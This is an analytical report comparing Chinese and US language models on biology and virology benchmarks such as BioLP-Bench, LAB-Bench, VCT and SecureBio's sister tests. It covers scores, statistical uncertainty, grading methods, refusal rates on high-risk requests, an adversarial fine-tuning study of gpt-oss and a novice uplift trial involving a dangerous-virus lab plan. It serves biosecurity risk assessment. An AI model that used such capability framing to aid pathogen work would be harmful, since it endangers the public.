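In laboratory troubleshooting, the gap between Chinese and US models depends heavily on the test. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's mid-2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1-0528 came first on ProtocolQA, where a model picks a remedy from a list. On BioLP-Bench, where a model must find the fault without a list, R1 scored less than half as high as OpenAI's o4-mini, and no other Chinese model did much better than R1. The BioLP-Bench gap is the more reliable result, and Meta found a similar gap with different models.

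### The tasks and the marking

BioLP-Bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, has 800 test cases, each a laboratory protocol with a deliberate mistake that would make the experiment fail. The model has to identify that mistake without flagging harmless changes, which a protocol can also contain. The protocols cover 11 common techniques, according to Meta. The answers are free text, so a second language model marks them by comparing each one with the original and altered passages of the protocol.

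LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Ho and Berg say it is meant to test whether AI systems can be useful assistants in biology research. In ProtocolQA, the part closest to BioLP-Bench, a typical question describes a disappointing result partway through a protocol and asks which change would improve it. SeqQA covers reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Cloning Scenarios has 33 hard problems in molecular cloning, in which biologists insert a piece of DNA into a carrier so that cells will copy it. *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces the successor to LAB-Bench, says these scenarios came from real projects. A program can mark all three parts by checking only the chosen letter.

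The usual expert baselines are 38.4% for BioLP-Bench, 79% for both ProtocolQA and SeqQA, and 60% for Cloning Scenarios. The Shanghai laboratory took these figures from the papers that introduced the tests. The BioLP-Bench experts needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some hands-on laboratory experience, so a model that outscores them may not outscore senior scientists. Their low score also shows that it is hard to find a single fatal mistake in a written procedure.

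### The Shanghai results

The table gives some of the scores in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, as percentages of correct answers. The models are ordered by BioLP-Bench score.

| Model | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | SeqQA | Cloning Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.8 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 44.6 | 63.9 | 62.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0 | 69.4 | 40.0 | 15.2 |
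| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 30.3 | 73.2 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 28.0 | 63.0 | 47.3 | 39.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 21.6 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 20.9 | 76.9 | 49.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 18.9 | 63.0 | 39.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 | 39.8 | 34.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 15.4 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 54.6 | 38.2 | 18.2 |
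| Mistral Small 3.1 | 14.7 | 47.2 | 33.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 12.2 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 11.4 | 48.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 9.1 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 38.9 | 37.7 | 15.2 |
| Expert baseline | 38.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 60.0 |

On BioLP-Bench, four US models beat every Chinese model, and two of them, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, also beat the experts. The best Chinese score was 21.6%, from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5. DeepSeek's R1 was 24.2 points behind o4-mini. That gap is more than ten times its standard error, which is about 2.3 points with 800 cases.

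This calculation treats the 800 cases as independent, which is too generous, since many of them involve the same technique. If there are m cases per technique, and a model's results on any two of them have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the cases are spread evenly over the 11 techniques, m is about 73. A correlation of 0.05 would then roughly double the standard error, to 4.9 points, and the gap would still be about five times that. For the gap to equal only two standard errors, the correlation would have to be about 0.38, which seems high for different mistakes in the same kind of procedure. Luck in the choice of cases is therefore unlikely to explain R1's low score.

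ProtocolQA gives much weaker evidence. The scores fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 108, the size of OpenAI's short-answer version, so the laboratory probably used 108 questions. If so, R1 answered 83 correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning 79, and o4-mini 70. R1's four-question lead over Claude is well under one standard error. Its lead over o4-mini is about two standard errors, but, as on WMDP chemistry, this is only one of many pairs that could be compared. The safest reading is that R1 was level with the best US models in the comparison. It scored 2.1 points below the experts, a gap of about half a standard error.

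Alibaba's Qwen3-32B shows the same contrast between the two tests as DeepSeek's model. With reasoning on, it answered about 68 ProtocolQA questions correctly, against 69 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 70 for o4-mini. On BioLP-Bench, which those two models led, it scored 18.9%, less than half of either model's score.

### Sequences and cloning

On SeqQA, R1 scored 13.6 points below o4-mini and 13.4 below Claude Sonnet 4. The gap with o4-mini would be more than three standard errors even if SeqQA had only 300 questions. R1 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and so did DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning. Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored 39.9%, almost exactly the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

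The test's designers expected people and models to use tools for SeqQA, but the laboratory ran it without any. A biologist would normally put a long DNA sequence into a program, whereas these models had to work from the text alone. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of what they could do with ordinary software, and the comparison with the 79% expert baseline is unfair to all of them. The ranking might also change with tools, because a model that is bad at counting letters may be good at running a program that counts them.

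R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning tied for the top score on Cloning Scenarios, with 15 of 33 questions correct. The standard error of that score is 8.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 63% and includes the expert baseline of 60%. Qwen3-32B got 8 correct, which is a little under two standard errors of the difference below the top score. The test can distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one, but it can't rank models this close together.

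The laboratory ran each cloning question three times and the other tests once. *BioAlchemy* (2026), which develops training data for biological reasoning, ran the same three LAB-Bench parts ten times each to measure how much a model's score varies from run to run. Even with repeated runs, the cloning scores are imprecise because there are only 33 questions.

The laboratory also ran three LAB-Bench parts that require looking things up, again without giving the models tools: LitQA2 (facts in papers), SuppQA (facts in the papers' supplements) and DbQA (facts in databases). On SuppQA, Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning scored 2.4%. Random guessing among five options would score about 20%, so these models probably declined to guess. The laboratory's example question from ProtocolQA includes an option stating that the information is insufficient. If the look-up parts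 also offer this option, a cautious model could choose it repeatedly and be marked wrong each time, although it is a sensible answer without access to the source.

This makes R1's strong results on those parts hard to interpret. On LitQA2 it scored 42.2%, against 42.7% for o4-mini and 18.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. R1 may have learned more of the literature than Claude, or it may just guess more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, also beat Claude, with 35.2%, which supports the guessing explanation.

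### The effect of reasoning mode

Reasoning barely changed scores on WMDP biology but changed scores on ProtocolQA substantially. The table shows the difference in points between a model without reasoning and its counterpart with reasoning.

| Models compared | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | SeqQA | Cloning Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1-0528 | +9.5 | +28.8 | +4.8 | +9.1 |
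| Qwen3-8B, off and on | +3.1 | +23.2 | +7.9 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | +3.5 | +16.7 | +3.6 | +3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | +2.3 | +10.2 | +9.9 | +6.1 |

DeepSeek's improvement on ProtocolQA, from 48.1% to 76.9%, is the largest in the table, but V3 and R1 are separate models with different training, so reasoning may not account for all of it. The two Qwen3 models show the effect of reasoning more clearly, because the laboratory changed only a setting. Qwen3-32B rose from 46.3% to 63.0%, a gain of 18 questions, or about 2.5 standard errors. In the Cloning Scenarios column, one question is worth three points, so the differences are mostly noise.

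ProtocolQA probably gains the most because a model can work out what each proposed remedy would do to the experiment and reject those that would make no difference or make matters worse. Recall questions like those in WMDP biology leave much less room for this kind of reasoning.

On ProtocolQA, turning on reasoning nearly closed the gap between a Chinese model and a US one, cutting Qwen3-32B's deficit to o4-mini from 18.5 points to 1.8. The laboratory ran Claude Sonnet 4 only with reasoning off, so Anthropic's best result may also be too low.

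On BioLP-Bench, by contrast, reasoning did not raise any model's score enough to close the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6% without reasoning, more than twice R1's score with it, so a lack of reasoning does not explain R1's lower score.

### Why R1 led one test and trailed on the other

Answer options are the most obvious difference between the tests, and a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose that a model could answer a fraction f of the questions with no options, and that on the rest it narrows the list to m options and guesses among them. Its multiple-choice score would then be

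s = f + (1 − f)/m

Suppose each model knew the answers to the same share of ProtocolQA questions as it got right on BioLP-Bench, and guessed on the rest. o4-mini scored 45.1% on BioLP-Bench, so it would score 56% on ProtocolQA by guessing among all five options and 73% by narrowing them to two. Its actual score was 64.8%, so the multiple-choice format alone could explain why it did better on ProtocolQA. R1 scored 20.9% on BioLP-Bench, so it would score 37% by guessing among five options and 60% by guessing between two, but it actually scored 76.9%. To reach that score, it would have had to eliminate every wrong option on many of the questions it didn't know. It seems more likely that the two tests require different skills.

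ProtocolQA questions describe what went wrong, so the model can reason back from the symptom to a cause. BioLP-Bench gives no symptom, so the model has to read through a whole procedure, find the detail that is off, and judge whether it would ruin the experiment or merely look unusual. A model that is good at diagnosis might still be bad at this kind of proofreading, especially if it tends to flag harmless changes.

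The same reversal appears among US models, though it is less extreme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning beat o4-mini by 8.4 points on ProtocolQA but lost to it by 14.8 points on BioLP-Bench. This suggests that the tests measure partly separate skills and that R1's pattern of scores is not unique to Chinese models.

The marking could also be at fault. A language model that grades free text might be too strict with some styles of answer, or too lenient with an answer that lists many suspected mistakes and happens to include the right one. Some of the lower scores look odd. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 14.7%, while DeepSeek-V3, which is more than twenty times larger, scored 11.4% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.4%. V3 beat both of the other models on SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios, so the style or format of its answers may have lowered its score on BioLP-Bench. It is less plausible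 that the gap at the top arose because the grader favoured its own developer's models, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic finished almost level there.

Contamination is possible too, as on WMDP, but nothing in the scores shows that R1 benefited from it more than its US rivals did.

The best way to isolate the effect of answer options would be to give the same models the same questions with and without them, which OpenAI's short-answer version of ProtocolQA makes possible. If R1 kept its lead on the short-answer version, the options would not be the reason for it, and the next explanations to examine would be the missing symptom and the grader. If R1 fell well behind o4-mini, its ProtocolQA score would seem to reflect skill at choosing between plausible answers.

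Neither test fully reproduces troubleshooting in a laboratory. ProtocolQA describes the symptom of a failed experiment, which a researcher would see, but it also gives a list of remedies that includes the right one, which a researcher would not have. BioLP-Bench has no answer options, but it leaves out the symptom. Its result deserves somewhat more weight because answering without options is closer to laboratory work and because the test is more than seven times as large as ProtocolQA.

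The laboratory's own summary gives each model a "safety score" for troubleshooting, which is the average of its error rates on the two tests, so a more capable model scores as less safe. R1's average error rate is 51%, against 45% for o4-mini. The six-point gap hides the contrast between the tests because it combines R1's large deficit on one with its uncertain lead on the other.

### Meta's and OpenAI's comparisons

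Meta ran BioLP-Bench on the same four models it had tested on WMDP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came first with 25.0%, followed by Meta's Code World Model with 17.7%, Llama 4 Maverick with 15.9% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder with 12.5%. The 95% interval on the 12.5-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder runs from about 9 to 16 points. As on WMDP, gpt-oss-120b had the advantage of reasoning at its highest level, but Maverick, which ran without reasoning, also scored slightly higher than Qwen3-Coder.

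Code World Model scored five points above the much larger Qwen3-Coder on this test, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, although it scored five points below Qwen3-Coder on WMDP biology. The reversal is another sign that knowing the facts WMDP covers does not translate directly into spotting a faulty protocol. Meta describes its model as level with or below similar open models on this test, which understates its result against Qwen3-Coder.

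The two sets of BioLP-Bench results also suggest that, in mid-2025, the gap between models with private weights and open-weight models was at least as clear as the gap between US and Chinese models. In the Shanghai tests, no open-weight model scored above 21.6%. All four Llama models scored 12% or less, so the best Chinese models were the strongest open-weight ones in that comparison. Among the private models, only GPT-4o, the oldest, scored below 28%. Meta's figure for gpt-oss-120b is a little higher than any Chinese score, but much closer to R1's 20.9% than to o4-mini's 45.1%. Different graders and settings could explain a difference of a few points between the two reports, but probably not one of twenty.

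In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers did this retraining themselves. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while letting it browse the web. They then compared the result with the leading open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own private model o3.

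The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. On the biology tests, it either scored slightly higher than the best existing open-weight models or differed from them by no more than chance could explain. These findings imply that in the summer of 2025 the best of the three Chinese models was also behind o3, and roughly level with a US open-weight model specially trained in the subject.

The comparison probably understates what a determined user could get from the Chinese models. OpenAI gave the extra training to gpt-oss, and anyone with the weights of R1 or Kimi K2 could train them in a similar way. Wallace and colleagues also had a reason to prefer a small difference, because the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, much as Meta's comparison supported the release of Code World Model.

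### Concordia AI's scores over time

Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks scores on some of the same tests each quarter for models from 15 developers. Comparing its report for the third quarter of 2025 with the Shanghai tests shows how the leading scores had changed.

| Test | Shanghai tests, July 2025 | Concordia AI, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Two models above the experts | Four models above the experts, including o4-mini |
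| Cloning Scenarios | Best score 45.5% | Two models above the experts' 60%, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning |
| SeqQA | Best score 62.7%, from o4-mini | Best score 71.5%, from GPT-5 at its high setting |

Every model that Concordia singled out on these tests is American. The rise on Cloning Scenarios is less dramatic than it looks, because the test has only 33 questions and passing 60% takes just five more correct answers than the best models had in July. The rise of nearly nine points on SeqQA is better evidence of progress, although the two sets of tests may have used different settings.

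Concordia also compared open-weight and proprietary models in each of its four domains (hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control). The most capable models were mostly proprietary, but overall the two groups had similar levels of capability and safety except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. This fits the BioLP-Bench results, but Concordia's comparison covers safety as well as capability, so weaker refusals could account for part of the gap.

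The platform's risk index also reflects safeguards, so it is a poor measure of the Chinese models' knowledge. The biology and chemistry indices for DeepSeek and Qwen rose early in the year and then fell. Better safeguards are a more likely reason for the fall than weaker knowledge in newer models.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching the second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If safeguards against misuse really were improving, a rise that large would suggest that capability was growing rapidly. However, it is not evidence that biological skill increased severalfold, because the rise could have come mainly from hacking or loss of control, and the new version of the platform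 may calculate the index differently.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested a more recent Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications), so refusals did not lower its score, though they may have lowered the scores of some US models. The result is much more favourable to Chinese models than the 2025 BioLP-Bench scores, but it comes from different tasks, so it can't show how far the gap on BioLP-Bench has closed.

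### Newer protocol tests

Several newer tests address the weaknesses that make the 2025 results hard to interpret. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' real requests to AI agents, describes a general move away from multiple choice. LABBench2 uses free-response tasks in more realistic contexts than the original LAB-Bench did. LifeSciBench grades free-response answers to expert-level life science tasks against a list of criteria.

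The new version of ProtocolQA resembles BioLP-Bench more than the old one did. According to *LABBench2*, specialists take a protocol and introduce an error that would cause an unambiguous failure. Some of the protocols are unpublished, which matters because a model that has memorized a published procedure can find the altered step by comparison, without understanding why the change would make the procedure fail.

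The new cloning tasks require a complete plan, including the DNA, the enzymes and every step. The model writes the plan in a simple formal language, and a program checks each component and simulates the whole procedure, so the tasks need neither answer options nor a grading model. Because the program only simulates the plan, someone would still have to carry it out in a laboratory to find out whether it works there.

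According to *K-Bench*, the biotechnology software company Benchling based BenchBench-Protocol on real edits that scientists made to published protocols, so the tasks reflect problems that people ran into. BioLP-Bench instead uses planted mistakes, and a model that is good at finding those may be less good at finding accidental ones.

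## Virology troubleshooting

Like BenchBench-Protocol, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) uses problems that scientists encountered in real work. The best US score on it rose from 43.8% in April 2025 to about 54% in June 2026. Several Chinese models have since scored between 50% and 57%, but only on the questions without images, so these scores don't show whether Chinese models have caught up.

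SecureBio, which developed VCT, has three newer tests that contain no images, so they allow a better comparison. The best Chinese models came within a few points of the best US scores when models had to pick the correct statements from a list, but the Chinese models were far behind when they had to write out an answer on very specialised biology.

### How SecureBio made the test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the test questions were written and selected. At conferences and by email, the team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience; the average was nearly six years. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with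 web search. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

Each question describes an experiment, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The subjects include isolating viruses, growing cells and manipulating genes. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

Much of the knowledge VCT covers is tacit. Researchers pick it up in lab meetings and hallway conversations and seldom write it down. Some of it is visual, since virologists often judge an experiment by looking at their cells.

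VCT is also harder to saturate because of the way it awards marks. Each question lists several statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect one. Suppose that a model judges any one statement correctly with probability q, and that its judgements are independent. Its chance of getting a question with k statements right is

P = q^k

With five statements, blind guessing succeeds once in 32 attempts, compared with once in four on WMDP. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly gets only about 44% of the questions right, and it would need to judge 98% correctly to get 90% right. These figures are rough because judgements about the same experiment are not independent, but they show why a model with good knowledge can still score below 50%. OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on WMDP, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025),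 but only 35% on VCT.

The highest score a model can realistically get may be somewhat below 100%, because the answer key may contain errors. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key, and the models may sometimes be right.

### The comparison with virologists

SecureBio gave each virologist questions from their stated specialities. The experts averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, but that was on the whole test. A fairer comparison uses only the questions each expert answered, and on that basis o3 beat 94% of the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% overall, beat 81%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test results were available.

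Specialists score poorly on VCT even in their own field. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer key represents a consensus among a few virologists, which individual experts were worse than expected at identifying. Language models were trained on the writing of many virologists, so they may be unusually good at identifying it. A model that beats the experts on VCT therefore gives advice closer to the consensus than a typical specialist would. This is useful in a laboratory, but it doesn't necessarily make the model a better virologist.

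Every Chinese model with a reported VCT score has also beaten the expert average easily.

### US scores from 2024 to 2026

The *Biological weapons development* page on TakeOverBench, an independent website, lists VCT scores for several US models released between o3 and GPT-5.5. The table uses these scores for models that have no SecureBio figure.

| Model and release or test month | VCT score | Reported by |
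|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Oct 2024 | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| o1, Dec 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench |
| o3, Apr 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Aug 2025 | 43% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release checkpoint, Apr 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Jun 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |

The best score rose by about ten points in fourteen months. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio gave the checkpoint's score a margin of error of 0.3 points, which accounts for variation over ten or more runs but not for the choice of questions.

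Like Gemini 3.1 Pro before it, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint outscored each virologist on the questions they both answered. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest VCT score of any model SecureBio had tested.

### Chinese scores on VCT

The earliest score for a Chinese model is DeepSeek-R1's 38.6%, which the technology news site eWeek reported in April 2025. That put R1 behind o3 and just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. eWeek did not say which questions R1 had answered. R1 reads only text, so it almost certainly took the 101 text-only questions, while the US scores in the same list cover all 322 questions. The score is consistent with this, since 39 correct answers out of 101 is 38.6% and no whole number out of 322 gives that figure. This isn't proof, because an average over several runs of the full test could also come to 38.6%.

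R1's score on the 101 questions has a standard error of 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 48%. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both fall within that range. R1 had clearly outscored the experts by early 2025, but its rank among the US models is unknown.

Most of the later scores come from Reflection AI, a US competitor of the Chinese developers. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other open-weight models, eight of them Chinese. Reflection AI used only the 107 questions without images from a revised, 279-question version of VCT released in July 2026. It ran each model on them three times at the model's highest reasoning effort.

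| Model | Date of result | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Apr 2025 | probably 101, text only | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | Nov 2026 | 107, text only, revised test | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nov 2026 | same | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | Nov 2026 | same | 50.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Nov 2026 | same | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Nov 2026 | same | each below 52% |
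| Virologists | – | text only, revised test | 21.1% |

The limit for the four models that share a row is inferred from the ranking, in which Beam and V4 Pro tied for third with 52%. Inkling 1T, an open-weight model outside the four Chinese families, came second with 55.5%. The best Chinese models were therefore about level with the best of the other open-weight models on this test. GLM-5.2 led V4 Pro by 4.4 points, but each score has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the order near the top could easily be due to chance.

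DeepSeek's score rose 13.4 points between R1 and V4 Pro, which would be about two standard errors if the two results were independent. The two versions of the test probably share many questions, which makes a real improvement more likely, but the two evaluators may have used different settings.

Reflection AI had a reason to welcome high scores from the Chinese models, because it justifies releasing Beam by arguing that the model adds no material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Meta made a similar argument for Code World Model. But a fixed answer key leaves little room for biased grading, and Reflection AI corrected a formatting quirk that would have caused some models' correct answers to be marked as missing.

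These results leave out Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the natural Chinese comparisons for Claude Opus 4.5. They also leave out Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded no virology results from the developers DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 gives a rough upper limit on Chinese models' scores as of spring 2026. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored higher on the full test than any other model SecureBio had tested, including leading open-weight models. Any Chinese model that SecureBio had run on the full test by then must therefore have scored below 52%.

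SecureBio's "Trends in Biology" dashboard, announced in June 2026, covers nine developers, more than three years of models and over a dozen measures. SecureBio runs every model through the same pipeline with identical settings, which removes many of the differences that make other comparisons unreliable. In the announcement, SecureBio highlights that frontier models have passed the expert baselines and that scores keep rising, but it doesn't compare Chinese and US developers.

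The dashboard also combines the test results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like item response theory, the method estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, so it can place models on one scale even if they were given different tests. Differences on that scale could be converted into a lag in months, but the position of a model with only a few scores will be uncertain.

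### Images and the text-only subset

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52%, which looks like a tie. But GPT-5.5 answered the full test and V4 Pro answered only text questions, from a later version. In the original test, the text questions make up 31.4% of the total, so a model's full score is

S = 0.314 × (text score) + 0.686 × (image score)

Suppose that GPT-5.5 got 60% of the text questions right and 48.4% of the image questions. Its full score would be 52%, but on the text questions alone it would be eight points ahead of V4 Pro. If it had the same full score but did better on the images than on the text, it would be behind V4 Pro on the text questions. Only text-only scores are comparable with the Chinese models' scores, and SecureBio charts them separately. Even then, both models should take the same version of the test.

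The virologists scored 22.1% on the full original test and 21.1% on the revised text-only questions, which suggests that the text questions are not much easier for people. But people are used to looking at cells, so a language model may not find the two kinds of question equally hard.

The text-only subset also makes a model that can't read images look more capable than it is. More than two-thirds of the original questions include an image, because many problems in a virology laboratory appear visually. A researcher using such a model would have to describe the image, and an inexperienced researcher might not know which details matter.

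### Refusals

US models' refusals also complicate the comparison, and SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores only partly solve the problem. An invented example with 200 questions shows what the correction does:

| | US model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 120 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 72 | 100 |
| Raw score | 36% | 50% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 60% | 50% |
| Score on the 120 questions both answered | 60% | 62.5% |

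The Chinese model leads by 14 points on the raw score, and the US model leads by 10 after the correction. But the 80 questions the US model refused were probably hard, since the Chinese model got only 25 of them right. On the 120 questions that both models answered, the Chinese model got 75 right and was slightly ahead. The fairest comparison uses only those shared questions, which requires the results for each question. From the US model's totals alone, an evaluator can tell only that it would have scored between 36% (if it missed all 80) and 76% (if it got them all right) had it answered every question.

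In SecureBio's tests, refusals sometimes cut a model's score by more than half. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on the molecular biology test and more than 90% on the human pathogens test, while GPT-5.4 refused 35% on the pathogens test. After correction for refusals, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both tests, but its corrected pathogens score is based on fewer than a tenth of the questions.

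The GPT-5.5 checkpoint did not refuse any VCT questions, partly because OpenAI had turned off its content filters for the assessment. Its score of 52.0% therefore needs no correction for refusals.

Refusals affect the Chinese models' scores much less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology requests much more often than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models did. CAISI's capability tests don't include virology, so they can't be used to check GLM-5.2's VCT score. Reflection AI ran BioTIER, a SecureBio test of whether models decline high-risk requests and answer harmless ones. None of the Chinese models declined more than 35.9% of the high-risk requests, compared with 61.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 64.6% for Beam. VCT questions are less alarming than those requests, so a model that rarely declines the requests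 is unlikely to lose many VCT points to refusals. The VCT comparison with gpt-oss-120b may be less fair, because Reflection AI marked refusals as wrong answers and did not count them separately.

### The sister tests

SecureBio has built three related tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. Both use the same all-or-nothing marking as VCT. World Class Biology consists of research problems that only a handful of specialists can solve, and it requires written answers. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes these tests as non-public, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

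None of the three tests has images, so they are better than VCT for comparing Chinese models with private US ones. The table combines SecureBio's results for the two OpenAI models with Reflection AI's results for the Chinese models. Where the table gives a range or an upper limit, the exact score is unknown and the bounds come from the model's place in the ranking.

| Model | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | World Class Biology |
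|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60% | – | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release checkpoint | 56.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.3% | 60% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59% | 60% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43–52% | 48–60% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 43–52% | 48–60% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43–52% | 60.7% | below 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43–52% | 60% | below 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% | 48–60% | below 43.4% |
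| Kimi K2.6 | 43–52% | 48–60% | below 43.4% |
| Expert reference | 33% | 31% | 14% |
| Number of questions | 200 | 100 | 96 |

On molecular biology, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored within about a point of GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard error is 3.5 points, so there is no sign of a gap between the best Chinese and US models. The other Chinese models scored at least seven points below Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

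On human pathogens, GLM-5.2 scored four points below GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence of a US lead because one standard error is nearly five points, and because Reflection AI used a version from July 2026, while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the earlier records on the other three tests but not on this one.

In World Class Biology, by contrast, Kimi K3 scored 20 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released only weeks before it. The standard error of the difference is 7.0 points if the 96 questions are treated as independent, but about 10 points if each of the 46 scenarios they belong to is counted as one question. The gap is therefore between two and three standard errors.

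The two evaluators also graded the written answers differently. Reflection AI used a jury of three language models, including Kimi K2.6 and one other Chinese model. Any favouritism towards Kimi K3 would have made the gap look smaller than it is, though stricter grading could have made it look larger.

SecureBio's scores for nominally the same model can differ by a few points between tests. In its GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio reported that the checkpoint scored 53.2% on World Class Biology. In a later report, it said GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% was about nine points above GPT-5.5's score, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The later figure may be for the released model, or SecureBio may have changed the settings. A six-point discrepancy is enough to cast doubt on Kimi K3's three-point lead over GPT-5.5 in molecular biology, but not enough to explain a 20-point gap.

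Refusals also affect scores on this test. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest. Counting refusals as wrong would lower its score to about 48%. Kimi K3's 47.9% is roughly equal to that lower score but about nine points below 57.2%.

The contrast between the sister tests resembles the earlier one between ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 did well on ProtocolQA, which gives answer options, and badly on BioLP-Bench, which does not. But World Class Biology also requires much rarer knowledge than the other tests, so the written format may not be the main cause of the gap.

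Reflection AI also ran two agentic tasks from SecureBio's ABC-Bench. Each has ten items, too few to rank models precisely. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 100% on one task, compared with 82.1% for Beam. On the other, Kimi K3 scored 46.2%, the highest of the thirteen models, and Beam scored 27.9%. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all the ABC-Bench tasks but did not set a record on any of them.

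A small trial by Reflection AI suggests that these scores may be a poor guide to how much a model helps a beginner. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, half of them with Kimi K3 and half with Beam. Both models had scored more than twice as high as the virologists on VCT, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Refusals, rather than missing knowledge, may have caused some of the zeros, especially in the Beam group.

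## Graduate-level science questions

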